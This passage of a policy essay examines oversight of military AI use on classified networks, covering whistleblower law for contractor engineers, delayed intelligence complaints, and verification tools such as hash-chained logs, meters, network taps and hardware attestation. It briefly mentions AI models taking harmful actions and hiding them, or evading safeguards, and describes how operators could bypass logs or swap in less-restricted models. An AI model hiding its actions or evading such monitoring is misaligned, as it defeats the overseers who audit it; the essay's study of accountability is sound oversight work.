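The average of 60% may also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose half the breaches are careless mistakes, and the superior suppresses 20% of the reports about them out of embarrassment. Suppose also that the superior ordered the other half, and suppresses every report about those. The average is still 60%, but the check now succeeds against 70% of the careless mistakes and none of the ordered breaches. A good record of catching mistakes, such as the NSA's, is therefore weak evidence that the same staff could stop something their leaders wanted.

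The figures are invented. Even checkers with separate superiors are not fully independent if they all rely on one filter, because all three may miss a breach that the filter misses.

A superior can also weaken a check before it produces any findings to suppress. In 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon office that oversees realistic weapons testing, from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year, and staffing later recovered in part, so the cuts were not necessarily meant to avoid bad test results. He had already removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. The lawyers and testers who remain will have noticed how quickly a secretary can remove senior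 staff or shrink an office.

### Giving insiders some independence

The supplier can set up part of a separate reporting line by itself. Its cleared safety researchers should report to someone other than the executive who sells to the government, and who has a clearance and access to the relevant compartments. At the Pentagon, compliance staff could send their findings to the unit's commander and an official outside the unit at the same time, so that neither can hold back the report from the other. Both officials still answer to the secretary, which is one reason to consider inspectors from outside the department as well. Staff who use these reporting lines also need legal protection, because a separate line is little use to an engineer who fears losing her job or clearance for reporting a problem.

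Rotation limits how far checkers come to share a unit's aims, but it also loses some of the knowledge that made them useful. A checker who needs three months to learn a unit's abbreviations and habits, and leaves after a year, spends a quarter of the posting learning. Moving checkers between units on the same network would preserve more of their expertise than sending them back to head office, and the changeovers could overlap by a few weeks. This is expensive but feasible on a network that needs two dozen reviewers, and it isn't feasible when three people cover a whole department.

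Access is harder to protect, because the government will not let a company decide who may read its secrets. A contract could still stop the unit under review from removing a checker on its own authority. The unit could suspend someone at once if it suspected a leak, but an official elsewhere in the department would have to confirm the decision within, say, five working days and record the reason. The supplier could then send a replacement with the same access. Moving work into a new compartment should trigger the same procedure, or units will use compartments to avoid it. These terms would not stop a secretary who wanted every outside checker gone, but they would force a lower-ranking officer to explain a removal to an official outside the unit.

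Some checkers need authority to stop a use of the AI, since a report about a bulk search may arrive after the unit has acted on the results. The Pentagon would object to giving a company's engineer that authority, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling the company's lawyers might object too. A government compliance officer could have it instead, and the supplier's staff could have the right to request a temporary halt. The authority could cover searches of data about Americans but not combat requests, which a checker would review afterwards.

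If the hold lapses after a day when nobody has ruled on it, a superior who wants the search only has to wait. If it instead lasts until a named official lifts it in writing, the superior can still overrule the checker but has to sign the decision. The NSA's green-card case worked roughly this way. One linguist stopped the collection in a day, apparently without asking anyone, but the 32 reports needed approval from another branch, and there is a record that the branch gave it.

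## Reporting a suspected breach through classified channels

The NSA linguist in the green-card case could stop the collection herself, but a supplier's engineer usually lacks that authority and has to report what she sees to someone who has it. Suppose an engineer is working on a classified network at an Army headquarters, fixing a fault that makes long jobs fail overnight. The latest job was to write profiles of 2,000 people in the United States. The model was using bought phone-location records and social media posts to work out where each person lives, works and worships, and whom they often meet. The unit has labelled the task "base security". The engineer thinks it breaks her company's limit on domestic surveillance, but she hasn't seen the order behind it, and someone may have threatened the base.

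### Keeping the evidence in place

She can't take a copy home. Removing classified material without permission can be a crime, and the unit could respond to questions about the profiles by accusing her. She can write a memo on the classified network that records the account, the time, the task number, the data sets and the identifiers of the log entries. She should give the memo the same classification marking as the job and give a copy to her company's cleared security officer to store in an approved safe. Otherwise the only copy may be on a system the unit can edit.

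She also has to rely only on what she saw in her own work. If she opens other folders to look for more profiles, the unit can fairly complain that she went beyond her need-to-know. An inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, has the authority to search those folders and can ask the unit to preserve its logs. She should request log preservation early, since many systems delete old logs on a schedule.

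### A broken law or only a broken contract

The main law protecting employees of Pentagon contractors is section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It bars reprisals, such as firing or demotion, against an employee who discloses certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain people. The wrongdoing can be a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a Pentagon contract, gross mismanagement of the contract, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee only needs to reasonably believe that her information is evidence of one of these.

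The profiles may well violate the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, including worship, but has exceptions such as authorised law enforcement. A file on where 2,000 people pray gives the engineer reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if an Army lawyer has approved it in an opinion she is not allowed to read. The violation must also relate to a contract. Misuse of the product supplied under the contract probably does, although a court might hesitate because the suspected wrongdoer is the customer.

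If the Army lawyer is right and the profiles are legal, the unit has broken only the supplier's usage limit. Section 4701 does not list breach of contract. The nearest category is abuse of authority, which it defines as an "arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority" inconsistent with the department's mission or with the successful performance of a contract. An officer who knowingly ignored the limit might fit that definition, but one who had a base to protect and thought the limit didn't apply almost certainly would not. An engineer who can point only to a broken contract term therefore can't count on section 4701 to protect her, and her position is weaker still if the limit appears only in the company's own policy.

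The equivalent law for intelligence agencies, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* (50 U.S.C. § 3234), is a little broader. Congress dropped the word "gross" from "gross mismanagement" in 2022, so the law now covers any mismanagement. Knowingly disregarding a signed contract is arguably mismanagement, even when the result is legal.

Reporting a breach is riskiest when the limit goes furthest beyond existing law. OpenAI's February wording largely followed existing law, so breaching it would usually break the law too. An engineer who reported a lawful use that broke the stricter ban Anthropic wanted would have the least protection. A contract could reduce this risk by requiring employees to report suspected breaches of its limits and forbidding the supplier to punish them for it. Until contracts do this, the engineer should describe the facts, name the law she thinks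 the unit may have broken, and mention the contract term.

### Whom she can tell

The unit's lawyer may be able to act fastest, by reading the order that afternoon and advising the commander to stop the job. But the lawyer represents the Army, not the engineer, and telling the lawyer may not count as a protected disclosure because both laws protect only disclosures to listed recipients.

| Recipient | What they can do | Listed in § 4701 (Pentagon contractors)? | Listed in § 3234 (intelligence agencies)? |
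|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's lawyer | Read the order, advise the commander to stop | Only if responsible for overseeing the contract | Only if a supervisor responsible for the subject, or the agency head's designee |
| Pentagon's inspector general | Obtain records, interview staff, recommend action | Yes | Yes, for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence community's inspector general | Investigate intelligence programmes, start an urgent complaint on its way to Congress | Probably not | Yes |
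| Armed services committees | Question officials, demand documents, restrict the Pentagon's funding | Yes | No |
| Intelligence committees | Do the same for intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes |

None of these people can both read everything and order the unit to stop. An inspector general can find out what happened but has to persuade the department to act. A committee can impose serious consequences on the Pentagon for a practice, though rarely within a week.

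Section 4701 also protects a report to a company official responsible for dealing with misconduct. The engineer should ideally tell the Pentagon's inspector general and also that official, if the official has clearance. Only the company can object under its contract, and the inspector general is much more likely to obtain the order.

Being listed as a recipient doesn't entitle someone to hear classified information. A senator may be allowed to read about the engineer's work even if the aide who answers the phone isn't, and section 4701 doesn't give the engineer permission to disclose classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* lists a toll-free number where the intelligence community's inspector general takes initial reports. A caller on an ordinary line can say that she has a classified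 complaint and ask for a secure meeting, but she has to keep the details for the meeting.

### Waiting for an answer

Section 4701 sets no deadline for anyone to investigate what the engineer reported. Intelligence work has a faster route for reporting an "urgent concern", which by law includes a serious or flagrant abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. If NSA analysts had ordered the profiles under a separate agreement with the supplier, the engineer could use this route. She would have trouble using it for a breach of contract alone, because officials could call her objection a policy disagreement.

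*Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, section 416 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, lays out the steps for reporting a complaint to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, so a credible complaint should reach Congress within three weeks. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee may still contact the committees directly, but she must first get instructions from the agency head on how to do so securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, and it bars courts from reviewing any of these steps.

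In 2019, a complaint reached Congress even though officials at first withheld it. An intelligence officer alleged, in a letter with a classified appendix, that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president on a call to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, did not forward it within seven days, and Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an urgent concern because the call was not an intelligence activity. Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it on 25 September, about six weeks after the officer wrote it. The complaint helped start Trump's first impeachment (Associated Press, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, 2026).

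Congress later dealt with part of that problem. A 2022 amendment gave the inspector general who receives a complaint sole authority within the executive branch to decide whether it is an urgent concern. Section 416 also lets the complainant tell a member of the intelligence committees that she has filed a complaint and when. The engineer could therefore alert Congress without disclosing any secrets.

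The channel worked much worse for a complaint that an intelligence employee filed on 21 May 2025. According to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026), the complaint alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. The complaint concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, whose office had to supply the security instructions.

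In June 2025 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The employee still wanted to go to Congress. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that Johnson's office and then her successor, Christopher Fox, asked Gabbard's office for instructions at least monthly. Gabbard told Fox in December that she had been unaware of the problem. She gave final approval on 30 January 2026, and Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on 2 February, more than eight months after the employee filed it. Only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence committees, could read it.

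Gabbard's office denied withholding the complaint and blamed the delay on the complaint's many classified details and a government shutdown. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said lawmakers had spent six months negotiating for it, according to Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026). Fox thought the complaint was not an urgent concern, though he called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a case. Even if the complaint had little merit, that wouldn't justify an eight-month wait for instructions, because Congress created the direct route for complaints that an inspector general does not find credible. A complaint about a secret AI programme could face the same difficulty, since its details might also be in a compartment.

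A bill before the Senate would shorten the wait. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the inspector general would have to provide security guidance within seven days of learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees. This would take the task away from the agency head, who may be the subject of the complaint.

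### If the company removes her

Suppose the unit learns who reported the profiles, and her company takes her off the project. Under section 4701 she has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The department can then order the company to reinstate her, with back pay and damages. If the department denies relief, or has issued no order after 210 days, she can sue the company and ask for a jury. Her employment agreement can't waive these rights.

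The company usually can't excuse itself by showing that a Pentagon official asked for her removal, unless the request was a "nondiscretionary directive" within the official's authority. It is still liable if it acts on an officer's comment to her manager that the unit would prefer someone else, but it may have a good defence if the officer issues a binding order barring her from the site. The department can consider disciplining the officer, but section 4701 doesn't let her sue the government for damages.

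Section 4701 does not apply to the intelligence community. Congress extended section 3234 to contractor employees there in 2018, but that section leaves enforcement to the president and gives them no right to sue. An agency head who dismisses one of the agency's own employees under certain national-security powers can avoid section 3234 by notifying the intelligence committees within 30 days.

Some people may be covered by neither law. Section 4701 excludes the intelligence community, which includes the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Section 3234 covers only six named agencies, including the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, plus any units the president designates. A contractor's engineer who works for Army intelligence therefore appears to be covered by neither law unless the president has designated her unit. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence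 Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* notes disagreement over whether protections for intelligence contractors are sufficient.

### If the government takes her clearance

The government can also end her work on the network by suspending her clearance, without involving her company. Section 3341 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers contractor employees, forbids officials to do this in retaliation for a lawful disclosure to recipients such as a supervisor or an inspector general. It also forbids retaliation through an "access determination", which it defines to include whether someone has a need-to-know. It may therefore apply if a unit leaves her clearance in place but moves the profiles into a compartment she cannot access.

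Proving retaliation is harder. She has to appeal within the contracting agency, where an inspector general gathers the facts but the agency head or a deputy decides. Even if her report contributed to the action against her, the agency can win by showing that it would probably have taken that action anyway, and the law gives "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the security threat. She can then appeal to the director of national intelligence. Damages can't exceed $300,000.

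She can't appeal a suspension imposed for an investigation if it lasts a year or less, and the agency head can certify that it needs to last longer. A year is long enough for the company to replace her and for the unit to finish the profiles.

Courts will rarely help a checker who loses a clearance, because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance over past convictions and a drinking problem. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether his job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, that the president's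 constitutional powers leave this prediction to the executive branch, and that outsiders have little expertise in making it.

Egan was not a whistleblower, but in *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000) a federal appeals court extended the rule, holding that the board could not review a claim that officials had suspended a clearance to punish whistleblowing. The rule could also undermine the engineer's lawsuit against her company. If the company says it removed her because she no longer had a clearance, a jury can consider whether that was its real reason, but probably can't decide whether the government was right to suspend her clearance.

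Under *Egan*, Congress may provide for outside review. Section 3341 bans retaliation but states that nothing in the section permits judicial review or a private lawsuit over the merits of a clearance decision. Caution is reasonable because a judge who wrongly restored a clearance could expose secrets, but this limit leaves the decision with the agency whose conduct the engineer reported.

She would keep her right to report if she lost her clearance or her job. The current section 416 covers former contractors whose complaints concern their time as contractors, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*. She would then have to report from memory, which is another reason to write the memo on the first day.

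### New duties for suppliers

A bill introduced on 29 September 2026 would give suppliers a much shorter reporting deadline, though for a different kind of problem. S. 5601, from Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand, covers companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a company must also have spent $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. It would have to report an acute national security risk to the Pentagon within 72 hours. The Pentagon would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees, so Congress could learn of the risk within ten days.

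The bill is mainly about threats to the models. Suppliers would report espionage, theft, sabotage and unauthorised access, and describe how they vet staff and protect model weights. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that they would disclose cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. This information would be useful to Congress, and an outside committee would learn some of it even if the Pentagon objected.

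But the engineer has found a model doing what its user asked. The bill's regulations would address risks "arising from the security practices of such contractors", not the conduct of a military unit, though a supplier might argue that a large illegal surveillance programme is itself an acute national security risk. The supplier would also be reporting to the department it was accusing. The bill could even make the engineer's position harder, since suppliers would have to report how they guard against insider threats as well. An employee collecting the identifiers of sensitive log entries may look like a spy to a program looking for leaks. In October the bill was still with the Senate Armed Services Committee.

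A separate proposal would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, from the law firm Wiley, the draft protects anyone who reports in good faith from "adverse contract action" based solely on that report. This would reassure a company worried about losing business more than an engineer worried about losing her security clearance.

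California's SB 53 has protected some employees of large AI developers since it took effect in January 2026. It was not written for a case like hers, because it mainly protects reports of catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It also doesn't authorize anyone to show classified records to California's attorney general.

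Democratic senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, introduced in June, comes closer. It would protect personnel who report AI misuse or civil liberties violations and give them confidential and anonymous channels, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. If "personnel" includes suppliers' employees, the engineer could report the profiles without first deciding whether they broke a law. Anonymity might not protect her for long, though, if only four people could have seen the failed job.

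## Records that an outsider can trust

The engineer who found the 2,000 profiles listed the identifiers of the log entries in a memo, but the memo won't help much if the unit edits those entries before an inspector general opens them. The administrators who run the log may answer to the same commander as the analysts. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for running AI on local devices, calls ordinary server logs "self-certifying" because the organisation that produces them also controls the system that could modify them.

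Before relying on such a log, a reviewer from outside the unit has to establish that nobody has altered it, that it is complete, and that the approved model and safeguards were running when the unit made its requests. Much of the recent research on these problems concerns treaties in which rival states would limit the AI they build or use. The methods can also help inside one country, although some are much better at finding a large secret AI programme than a single forbidden search.

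### A chain of fingerprints

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short "fingerprint". SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same fingerprint.

The logging software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

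h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i, and the chain starts from an agreed value, h(0). Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry before it. The operator sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body at fixed times, perhaps every hour. The outside body doesn't need to see any of the entries.

Suppose a log has three entries and the operator lodges the fingerprint h(3), which is 5e20 (invented and cut to four characters). An officer later changes "40,000" in the second entry to "40".

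| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, reports on a foreign brigade, 6 people in the US | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:05, phone location file, 40,000 people in the US | a94d | 03fb |
| 3 | 09:20, spare parts list, 0 people in the US | 5e20 | c618 |

If the officer changes only the text, a reviewer who recomputes the second fingerprint gets 03fb, while the log still shows a94d. A more careful officer would also replace the second and third fingerprints. The log would then be internally consistent, but it would end in c618, and the outside body holds 5e20. The officer can't hide the change without also changing the outside body's copy.

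The reviewer now knows that someone changed at least one of the three entries, but not which one or what it used to say. More frequent deposits narrow the search and leave less time for undetected editing, since no record outside the network would reveal a change made before the next deposit. The engineer could have helped by copying the entry's fingerprint into her memo. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a similar precaution for machines, in which any system that refers to a log entry keeps its own copy of the fingerprint and later checks that the log still contains it.

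The same work suggests arranging the fingerprints as a Merkle tree. The software combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. A reviewer then needs only 20 other fingerprints to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, whereas a simple chain would require the text of every later entry. This would suit need-to-know rules, because a reviewer admitted to one compartment could verify its entries without reading entries from any other.

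Neither arrangement can reveal a request that nobody logged. If an analyst reaches the model through a connection that bypasses the logging software, the software computes its next fingerprint from the next request it receives. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the unlogged request never gets a number. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* assumes that every message is logged correctly, and acknowledges that an attacker who can keep messages out of the log, or log them wrongly, could escape detection. A separate logging device could sign each fingerprint with a private key that exists nowhere else. This would stop administrators from forging entries, but they could still route a request around the device.

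The AI model shouldn't be able to change the log either. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) warns that models with authorised access to classified networks could take harmful actions and try to hide them.

### Looking for requests that nobody logged

To find unlogged requests, a reviewer needs a second measurement that doesn't depend on the logging software. For example, a meter on the machines that run the model might record as much computing work as 1,000,000 typical requests would need, while the log contains only 940,000 requests. Work equal to 60,000 typical requests, or 6% of the total, would be unexplained. Technicians may have run test prompts, some jobs may have crashed and restarted, the day's requests may have been longer than usual, or someone may have used the model through an unlogged connection. The gap is a reason to ask for the technicians' test records, but it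 doesn't prove a breach.

Counting tokens, the word fragments a model processes, gives a fairer comparison than counting requests, because one request can be a hundred times longer than another. Commercial services already report token use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI in use, judges that companies could comply in the near term if a regulator required them to record it for every request. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes tying each count to one run of a particular model, so that a provider cannot easily falsify it. But if the program that counts tokens also writes the log, a request that bypasses the program will be missing from both the count and the log.

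A physical meter avoids this dependence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe sensors outside the AI chips, such as electricity meters. One of their methods starts with the number of hours the chips were active and works out how many of those hours the declared work explains:

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak speed achieved)

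Suppose the chips were active for 1,000 hours, and the logged requests would have taken 376 hours at peak speed. Chips rarely reach peak speed, partly because they have to wait for data. If they ran at 40% of it, the requests account for 376 ÷ 0.40 = 940 hours, leaving 6% of the active time unexplained. At 37.6%, the requests account for all 1,000 hours, and at 45%, they account for only 836, leaving 16% unexplained. A modest disagreement about how efficiently the chips ran can therefore create or eliminate the gap.

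Baker and colleagues report that the share achieved can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. When Meta trained Llama 3, the time of day alone changed training speed by 1–2%. Baker and colleagues propose that the reviewer assume a high share, which leaves less room to hide but causes more false alarms.

The unit's 2,000 profiles might take 20 requests each, or 40,000 in all. On a network that handles a million requests a day, that is 4% of a day's work, so a meter accurate to within 5% could miss it, and would never detect a single search. Baker and colleagues set out to detect violations that use thousands of AI chips for months, and they expect that smaller deployments could be missed because of the sensors' margins of error.

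A network tap could detect much smaller gaps because it records messages instead of computing work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing one on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute fingerprints of all the traffic and send only those to the verifier. An optical splitter would give the operator an identical copy of whatever the verifier receives, so the operator could confirm that nothing else was leaving. The operator would store the messages. If the verifier later asked about a fingerprint, the operator would have to supply the matching message to a secure computing facility, which would check it without showing it to the verifier.

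On a classified network, this would let outsiders hold evidence without holding classified information. However, random checks often miss rare breaches. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detecting falsification of 0.1% of records. If only 10 records in a million are false, that chance falls to about 3%, and the reviewer would need to check about 260,000 of the million records to raise it to 95%. A program inside the network could instead try to match every fingerprint to a log entry, though engineers would first have to work out which pieces of network traffic belong to which request.

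The tap is still a design, though its inventors think a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It also relies on physical monitoring to ensure that no cable bypasses it. It would miss a request typed and read inside the data centre, or one sent to a second copy of the model elsewhere. Taps between the servers would record more, but Baker and colleagues point out that traffic at 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so those taps would have to sample the traffic or analyse it immediately.

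### Which model was running

Even a complete log can mislead a reviewer if someone has switched off the use filter or swapped in a model that refuses less. Remote attestation is a way for hardware to sign a statement of the software it loaded. It usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a private signing key in the chip, where the machine's owner should not be able to read it.
2. When the machine starts, it records a fingerprint of each piece of system software as it loads.
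3. The reviewer sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the fingerprints and the number, which shows that the statement isn't an old one.
5. The reviewer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.

Engineers can extend this to the model. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which a start-up program compares the model's weights with fixed fingerprints and will not load a model that doesn't match. The fingerprints are part of the software that the hardware attests to, so an administrator can't replace them without detection. If the Pentagon retrained the model on classified data, the new version would fail this check until someone approved it. That would be a good time to repeat the refusal tests. The use filter and its settings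 could go in the same software package. If the integrator runs the filter on another server, that server needs its own attestation.

The system also ties connections between its services to a particular log. Small programs called proxies check each other's configuration, including the identity of the expected log, before passing anything on. If a model on a classified network accepted requests only through such a proxy, an analyst would find it much harder to avoid the log, and the reviewer would depend less on meters.

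An attestation at start-up doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with the software since. Baker and colleagues suggest requesting new attestations at random times, but note that this may be incompatible with an air gap. A machine inside the network could send the requests instead, though the reviewer would then have to trust that machine. An administrator might also restore a server from an old backup, erasing the evidence of what it had done since that backup. A counter inside the chip that can only go up would make this easier to detect, because it would show that the chip had signed more records than the operator could produce.

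Reviewers can also test afterwards which model produced an answer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that saves some of the model's intermediate calculations, so that a customer can recompute a selected part in protected hardware and compare the results, which would not match if a different model had been used. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a fingerprint of its model in advance and has to supply mathematical evidence about randomly chosen requests. This requires storing about one kilobyte per token, or a terabyte a day for a million requests of 1,000 tokens each. The paper analyzes cheating by a provider that wants to save money, for example by substituting a cheaper model. A unit that wants to hide one search needs to cheat much less often.

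### Who holds the keys

On an air-gapped network, the operator controls the machines and the rooms they are in, so it matters a great deal who controls the keys. The manufacturer supplies the chip's signing key, and the reviewer has to trust that the manufacturer didn't keep a copy. A different key is used to approve the system software. The hardware vendor normally controls this approval, though Baker and colleagues think a verifier could take it over. If the operator's administrators controlled it, they could approve a version with the filter turned off, and the chip would correctly attest that approved software was running.

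The list of approved fingerprints needs the same protection. Any change to it could require signatures from both the supplier and a Pentagon official outside the unit, and the outside body could keep a copy of the list. Because the classified system is not connected to the internet, someone would also have to carry in the manufacturer's notices cancelling compromised keys. Until a notice arrived, a chip with a known flaw could still pass the check.

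Chips have not always protected their keys well. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware security technologies. An operator with unlimited private access to the machine has a considerable advantage over that student.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware designed to resist tampering by its owner. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor that controls all data going in and out. If someone tried to break in, the device would erase its signing key. A supplier could also encrypt its model so that it ran only on particular devices with the required safeguards, which would make hidden second copies harder to run.

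These devices could also enforce rules. Their designers suggest that a device might block its AI chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months. To a commander, that would look like an off switch that someone else controls, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives suppliers a reason to avoid anything like it. But a device could instead only sign records, which would give a reviewer evidence without giving anyone a veto over the chip's use.

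The reviewer would also need to know that the devices weren't faulty from the start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme in which inspectors would test about one finished device in every thousand. This would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but less than a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules on how a model is used. In a classified data centre with a few hundred devices, inspectors would therefore need to test far more than one in a thousand.

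### How ready the methods are

Researchers disagree more about how much engineering these methods still need than about whether they could work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains the basic trade-off. Protected hardware is fast but requires trust in the vendor. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without disclosing its contents, don't require that trust but take much more computation. Methods that need less computation, such as fingerprinting a model's internal activity, give only statistical assurance. Physical inspection is already possible, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

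| Method | How ready it is | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Chained log with outside deposits | Uses standard cryptography | Making sure every request reaches the log |
| Token records | Near-term, according to *Beyond Training* | Keeping the counter independent of the log |
| Power meters | Unsolved technical problems, according to Baker and colleagues | Reducing the margin of error |
| Network tap | Design only | Building it, and repeating AI calculations exactly enough to check them |
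| Attestation by existing chips | Available on some AI chips | Resisting an owner with physical access |
| Purpose-built guarantee hardware | Feasible, but early versions may be less secure, according to Petrie and colleagues | Tamper-proofing and production |
| Physical inspection | "Currently deployable", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Labour, and the time between visits |

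The UK AI Security Institute used existing protected hardware in a pilot that ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a system and reports a test in which the messages captured by an outside receiver matched what the system had declared to its users. These results show that parts of the technology work when the people running it cooperate, but not that it would withstand an operator who wanted to defeat it.

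Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could circumvent both the built-in chip features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are closer to ready, though it is uncertain how well they would work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reviews 28 ways to verify a ban on certain AI research, including record-keeping and chips that run only approved models, and also finds that some are not ready to use. He thinks outside inspectors would struggle to confirm that an automated review of computer code happened every time it should. A reviewer has the same difficulty with a use filter, because having an approved filter installed doesn't prove that every request went through it.

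### From rival states to one government

Some of this is easier inside one country. Baker and colleagues prepare for a country whose chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all work together to deceive the verifier. The Pentagon would find it harder to organize this secretly, because many of the companies have other customers and reputations to protect. A congressional committee could therefore reasonably accept a signature from an American chip that the Chinese government would not. The Pentagon also has its own reason to want reliable logs, because they help it catch spies.

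Fingerprints and checks inside a secure facility let a treaty partner prove that it is complying without handing over its models. The same techniques let an operator prove compliance without disclosing its intelligence reports.

Limits on use are harder to check than treaty rules, which can often refer to something measurable, such as how much computing went into training a model. A usage limit depends on what a request means, and a military unit can break it with one search on a few chips. Inspectors could tell the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, because the two gave off different neutron radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes this case and argues that AI has no comparable measurement for predicting harm.

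States also have ways of checking each other that a legislature or supplier lacks. Espionage is one of the six methods in Baker and colleagues, but neither Congress nor an AI company has a spy agency to use against the Pentagon. Satellites can help find a secret data centre, but not a second copy of a model on a few servers inside a classified compartment. A state that catches its treaty partner cheating can also stop complying itself, while a supplier has only its contract and the courts. Congress can cut a programme's funding, but only if it knows the programme exists.

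*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which looks at how the United States could reassure other countries about its AI, makes a proposal that would also suit domestic checks. The government would write down guarantees about how its models behave, limit access to any version without those guarantees, and audit that version's use. Attestation could support this because a version with fewer safeguards would have a different fingerprint. If the log recorded the model's fingerprint with every request, a reviewer could see which accounts used that version and how often.

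### Purpose, use and release

Even a complete, unaltered log from the approved model would record only what a user asked and what the model answered, not why the user asked or how anyone used the answer. The parties could require the unit to file a fingerprint of the written order before a search, which would stop anyone from rewriting the justification afterwards but not from writing a false one beforehand. The fingerprint also wouldn't help if no system recorded how the answer was used.

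Even the fingerprint can leave a secret network only if an official with release authority agrees. Its 64 characters contain nothing readable, but the official could still reasonably object. If the log gained only one short entry between two deposits, someone holding both fingerprints could try likely entries until one matched. Adding a random value to each entry would prevent this. A burst of deposits might suggest an operation was under way, so the operator should send them at fixed times. A spy could also disguise a stolen secret as a fingerprint, so a second machine should recompute each one before it leaves.

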